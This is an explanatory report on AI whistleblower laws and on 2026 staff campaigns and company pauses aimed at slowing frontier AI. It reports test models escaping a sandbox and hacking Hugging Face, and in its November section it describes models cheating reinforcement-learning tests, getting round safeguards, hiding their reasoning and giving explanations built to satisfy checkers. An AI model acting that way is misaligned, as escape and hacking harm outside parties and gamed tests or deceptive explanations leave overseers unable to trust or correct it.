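California became the first state to put some of these ideas into a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send regular updates to anyone who uses it.

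*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The law's protections now cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

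The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply much more broadly. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents | All current and former employees and contractors |
| What they could report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, or weak security around a leading system |
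| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers who can act |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | The job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

Neither would protect someone who went to a newspaper or posted on social media, so neither meets the fourth demand of the Right to Warn letter, and neither would have covered Kokotajlo's public criticism. But the federal bill forbids employers to discriminate against whistleblowers in the terms of "post-employment", and no contract could waive its protections. If OpenAI had cancelled his shares because he reported a specific danger to Congress, he would probably have had a case under it.

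Both also require a fairly definite danger. An engineer could report that a model had helped testers design a pathogen and that managers were ignoring the danger. She would have more trouble reporting a complaint like Leike's, that her team had too little computing power and the company's priorities were wrong.

It can also be hard to prove why an employee was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the federal bill, an employee in her position would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But she would first have to show that she had reported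 the kind of danger the bill covers, and SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, would probably exclude most concerns about a consumer product.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has passed comparable whistleblower laws for other industries, including nuclear power in 1978 and later the airlines. Senator Chuck Grassley's office said 22 groups had written in support of his bill. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce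 it.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, has included whistleblower protection in his plans. In June, a draft from two House members combined such protection with a three-year override of state laws on how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. One of its successors, the FRONTIER Act, might have replaced California's rules with weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the act's two authors, is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

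### The pace of development

OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. That September, it released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's releases show no visible gap that anyone could attribute to the safety researchers' leaving, though both models might have been safer, or a later model might have come sooner, if they had stayed.

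None of the four demands in the Right to Warn letter would have required a company to delay a model, and neither would SB 53's whistleblower rules or Grassley's bill. An employee with full legal protection can still find that nobody acts on what she reports. According to a New York Times report summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff warned that the company was supervising its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

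A protected report could slow development if it reached somebody with the power to stop a project. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a frontier model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To act in time, the Secretary would need to learn of the risk while the model was still inside the company, quite possibly from an employee.

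## AI staff call for a slowdown in 2026

A warning from inside an AI company can slow development only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, and in mid-2026 nobody could slow the whole industry at once. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies asked the US government to help create a way to do so. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training, and Anthropic had delayed its next model. Both had also kept releasing new models, and Google had released four in about five weeks.

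### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The employees asked the government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

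In 2026, 1,134 AI staff asked the US government only for the means to slow AI down later, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Gold wrongly reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they had urged the government to slow AI down.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison wrote about it on his blog. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

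The signers were a small minority of the staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who took workforce sizes from LinkedIn. By this count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

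The organisers probably could not have got these people to sign a call for a pause. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge. But Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. All three could agree that a way to slow down would be useful. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately wrote of "pacing" and left the worst dangers vague so that people with different views of the risk could sign.

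There is also a practical reason to ask for the tools first. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that nobody could safely invent a way to slow AI in the middle of a crisis, and that a badly designed one could do more harm than good. Companies that would slow down only if they could check on each other would need inspectors and agreed measurements in place beforehand, and these take time to set up.

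Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signers had softened their message too much. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was small or very large, the authorities would close it at once, and a statement from the engineers about better commutes would look bad. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because a reader could take it to mean today's hacking incidents when a signer meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get the signatures. The vagueness limits what the signatures can prove, since a government could grant everything in the letter without ever slowing anything down.

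### What public names can do

An engineer who worries that her work is harmful may not know how many of her colleagues agree. Suppose 60% of a company's researchers want to slow down, but each of them guesses that only 20% do, and nobody will speak up unless she thinks at least 40% agree with her. They all keep quiet, and each takes the silence as evidence that her guess was right.

Even if every researcher privately learned the true figure, each might still keep quiet because she wouldn't know that the others had learned it. They need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible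 once people at the various companies, in China as well as America, can see that the others also want to slow down.

The list of signers shows which employees support a slowdown, but it can't show that most of a company's employees do when fewer than one in ten have signed. An Anthropic engineer with doubts could see that her chief executive had signed, which made it safer to raise them at work. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 did not give their names, so they added to the total but colleagues could not look them up and talk to them.

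Rival companies could learn less about each other from the signatures. A company in an assurance game would want tools for slowing everyone down, because they would reassure it that the others were slowing too. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want them, because it would accept a limit on itself if a government imposed the same limit on its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both have given their endorsements while intending to race for as long as nobody stopped them.

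### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon had signed the letter too. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, six weeks after it appeared, and publicly explained why he thought his former colleagues kept working. According to a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing.

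Several people then spoke publicly while still in their jobs. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic backed parts of Coxon's account. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on September 11 that he was worried AI would kill everyone, and resigned the following month. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, described that week as "a bit of a dam break" and said researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

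Six people told the New York Times that AI workers were also urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. In Congress, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a new agency to regulate AI.

Anthropic probably lost little labour when Coxon resigned, since it could presumably hire another pretraining researcher. His resignation had an effect through what he told the public and the people he prompted to speak. By the time he left, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and more than 1,300 employees had signed a letter about losing control. If he had resigned a year earlier and said the same things, reporters might have given him much less attention.

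The researcher Joe Benton instead moved to METR, which evaluates the companies' models and publishes its findings. In Hirschman's terms, this is partly exit and partly voice, because his work now contributes to outside scrutiny of the developers. Jan Leike and John Schulman, by contrast, joined a competitor when they left OpenAI in 2024.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. Its founders want to strengthen safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be asking whether to leave, and suggested that those who stay ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

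Holding a company to its own promises is easier than asking for new ones, because managers can't say the demand is unreasonable. But this only works while the promises remain in place. Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Members of the coalition would need to object when a company rewrites a commitment as well as when it breaks one.

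### Pauses in August and promises in September

The companies had begun to slow some of their work before Coxon resigned. In the week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said on a podcast on July 28 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger level in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

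OpenAI also paused some of its training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had likewise stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Anthropic disclosed this only at the start of September. In mid-August it had said publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A competitor deciding in August whether to slow down therefore had no way to know that Anthropic already had.

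The week Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Anthropic had already pledged to slow down if others did.

Two offers like these don't guarantee a slowdown. If each company waits for the other to slow down first, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. They would also need to agree on what counts as slowing down, when to start, and whether Google and xAI have to join. Antitrust law makes it risky for them even to discuss such an agreement.

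In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on September 12 for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all said they agreed.

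Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he thought that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, which would have left researchers with nothing useful to do. Studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes that current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The weakness of the 2023 models is a better argument than competition for continuing that year, though it also suited his company, which was then trying to catch up with OpenAI.

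Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The evaluators matter for the later steps because they could tell other companies whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

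### Pachocki's shared limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most specific proposal for a possible agreement between the companies. On November 22 he suggested that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea.

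A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures, which are logarithms of perplexity measured on the company's own code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, we can convert them into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next piece of text.

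| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in perplexity can evidently go with large differences in what a model can do. This makes perplexity a sensitive measure but a hard one for companies to share. Developers test their models on different text, and if two companies' tests gave results 0.06 apart for equally capable models, one company could think it was safely short of the next danger zone while the other thought it had reached it. Pachocki acknowledged that companies would first have to agree on how to compare their figures.

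He also acknowledged that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers, without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still build more dangerous systems, unless the "other measurements" detected the added capability. The limit would mostly restrict pretraining, where Pachocki expects AI to start producing many advances in quick succession, perhaps as soon as 2027.

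Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public answer from another developer the day after he published his proposal. Still, the proposal was a start on defining a slowdown, which is necessary before a company can keep a promise to slow down "if others do."

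### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wants to use the time to align the model better and to protect its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. If most of them had been working on capabilities, these transfers took far more labour away from that work than the September resignations did.

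Amodei called six weeks very substantial. He wrote that America's leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay could use up nearly half of its lead, unless the rival also slowed down.

Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future ones more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

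The length of the wait matters a lot. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days and would otherwise start using each one immediately to help build the next. A 14-day wait covers 16% of that period, so the company can still use the new model for most of its successor's development. A 60-day wait covers two thirds of it. With a 90-day wait, each model would become available for research only when its successor was finished, so the company would always be working with the older one. Anthropic's rule is therefore a mild version of what Amodei wants from Congress, though he describes it as an experiment.

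### What carried on

OpenAI began a new training run on August 28, less than three weeks after its delay of Astra made the news. On September 1 it said it would soon release Astra broadly, although the model had reached the critical level for hacking. Only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first. The same day, Anthropic released updated models whose safeguards would interrupt users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic released another model ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more on November 9.

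Google announced no comparable delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. If Google continues at this pace while Anthropic waits six weeks, it may gain that much time on Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on November 19 and reached $2 trillion in value on its first day, but fell to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A listed company has to explain to its shareholders why it is holding products back.

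The Trump administration did not offer the help the July letter had asked for. On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. But the United States would still be ahead after a pause of a few weeks, by Amodei's estimate of the American lead. Bessent's argument is stronger against a long pause that China did not join.

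On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies to regulate themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but it has no legal force. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, which may bring him into conflict with the Democratic Congress that takes office in January.

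The White House did agree with China that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments trust each other, but it does not limit what either country builds. The state newspaper China Daily had objected to the idea of a global safety framework that left China out. This suggests that Beijing wants to help write the rules, but it does not show that China would slow down. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer who signed the letter, was more hopeful and wrote that China had indicated that it wanted to work together on safety.

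### How much the staff caused

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) credited elite researchers with reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. The rival explanation is that OpenAI's agents frightened the executives by attacking Hugging Face, and that the companies would have slowed down regardless of what their staff said. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

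| Date in 2026 | Incidents and staff | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic calls for a way to slow AI worldwide |
| Mid to late July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack; staff publish their letter on July 28 | Altman says AI may need pacing |
| August | | OpenAI delays Astra; OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September 6 | | Pachocki writes that no company can keep scaling at full speed much longer |
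| September 8 to 11 | Coxon resigns, colleagues speak out, and Mishkin announces the coalition | Altman offers to slow down alongside rivals |
| September 12 | | Amodei's first essay |
| By October 26 | | Anthropic decides to delay pretraining |
| November 22 | | Pachocki proposes shared limits |
| November 24 | Axios reports on divisions among staff | |
| November 30 | | Amodei's second essay |

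Coxon's resignation came after the August pauses, so it can't have caused them. The attack and Anthropic's own incidents are enough to explain them. Anthropic tied its pause to those incidents, and OpenAI delayed Astra because of what the model might be able to do.

The attack also caused much of the staff's alarm. Nine people told the New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met after the attack to discuss what to do, and Coxon said such incidents had increased his fears. If an employee frightened by the attack persuaded her managers to slow down, both she and the attack contributed to the slowdown.

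The worry began before the attack. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Andrew Curran, an industry commentator, says attitudes among people he knows at the companies began to shift that month, as they saw new models become more capable and more persistent. The July letter is about AI automating research and does not mention the attack. Amodei gave faster progress as his first reason and the attack as his second.

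The staff's influence is more plausible in September. OpenAI could have responded to the attack by building better test environments and changing nothing else. But Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers worried the problem went deeper, and that it was apparently "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. Altman then made his conditional offer at a meeting with employees, the same week some of them were asking for a pause. Altman had already talked about pacing in July, so Coxon probably affected the timing of the offer more than his general view.

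It is harder to credit Coxon with Amodei's first essay, which appeared four days after Coxon left. It was 3,800 words long and committed the company to letting in outside evaluators, so Amodei had probably started preparing it before Coxon's departure. But Amodei had signed the July letter himself, and he borrowed its title for the essay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted him to talk less about doom. When hundreds of his employees publicly took the opposite view, he had a good answer for those investors, which was that he could not risk losing the employees.

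Amodei says that no security or safety incident prompted the delay announced in November. Anthropic had decided on the delay by October 26, so Axios's November report can't have caused it. The remaining possible causes are pressure from staff, the longer-term effect of the attack and Amodei's own beliefs, and no public evidence shows which of these led to the delay.

Staff and management were also harder to tell apart in 2026 than at Google in 2018. Pachocki signed the staff's letter and wrote OpenAI's proposal for a limit. On September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Researchers as senior as Pachocki did not need to resign or petition to be heard. A junior engineer who signed the same letter may have contributed mainly by showing Pachocki and Amodei that their staff would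 support them.

### Objections to companies setting the pace

Many people who want AI to slow down don't want AI companies to decide when and by how much. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told Axios that "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" to keep humans in charge. He wanted governments to stop companies from creating superhuman autonomous systems. Some of the July signers held a milder version of this view. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding regulation, saying the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the pace of progress to be decided democratically, and pointed out that voters and officials need information from the companies to do that.

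Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides when the model is safe enough to train. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check both if Anthropic let them see the schedules and publish what they found. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's October assessment, so the public may still have to trust the company about much of this.

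Other critics distrust the regulators more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. He also thought that the largest companies would help write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict on the plan. A rich company could survive a required 90-day wait more easily than a new one. But Amodei wants the requirement to apply only to frontier developers, so it would not affect most start-ups unless they began to train frontier models.

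The accusation of marketing is older. When Anthropic called for a way to slow AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional pledge "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", meaning that one of its rivals will never slow down. It also notes that Anthropic had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the documents for its share sale on October 26. Five weeks later, after the sale, Amodei presented such a delay to the public as leadership on safety.

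The share documents are evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay, though, because a company can face legal trouble for false statements in them. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes Anthropic did move something. Frightening news also does not reliably help to sell the company's shares. They rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. A week earlier, the shares had briefly fallen below their original sale price on the morning Axios reported that staff feared the company's models.

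Marketing might explain when Amodei published his essays and how he described the delay, but not why an employee would sign a letter under her own name or why Coxon would leave before he received any stock. A company that only wanted publicity also would not need to stop releasing new models and lose revenue and part of its lead. Even a sincere company, however, can choose a delay it can easily withstand, and Anthropic had released two updated models three weeks before it announced the delay.

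### The divisions in November

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. By this time, employees were arguing about whether the companies should release their newest models or keep training new ones. Some thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

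They had two main worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The first was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for passing tests, because an advanced model can learn to cheat on the tests and get round the safeguards instead. The second was that models increasingly hide how they reach their answers, and that the most advanced ones give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. One researcher told Axios that if companies build models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them. Pachocki's milestone of a better monitor addresses the worry about hidden reasoning, but his limit on perplexity would do little about reinforcement learning.

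Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from people who might misuse it, but it would not stop the model from escaping, as OpenAI's test models did in July, or from helping to build a more powerful successor. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could delay its releases. When he signed the July letter, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote that if rules apply only to public models, the most advanced systems may end up where independent experts can't examine them and only a few people can use them.

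Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a conflict between workers who fear the risks and managers who want to keep their company from falling behind competitors. Several workers doubted that the managers took safety seriously. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

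Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models. This gave employees who objected to their release much of what they wanted, at least for a time. It did not satisfy those who wanted training to stop, because Anthropic still plans to start pretraining its next model in January unless Amodei decides the safety work needs more time.
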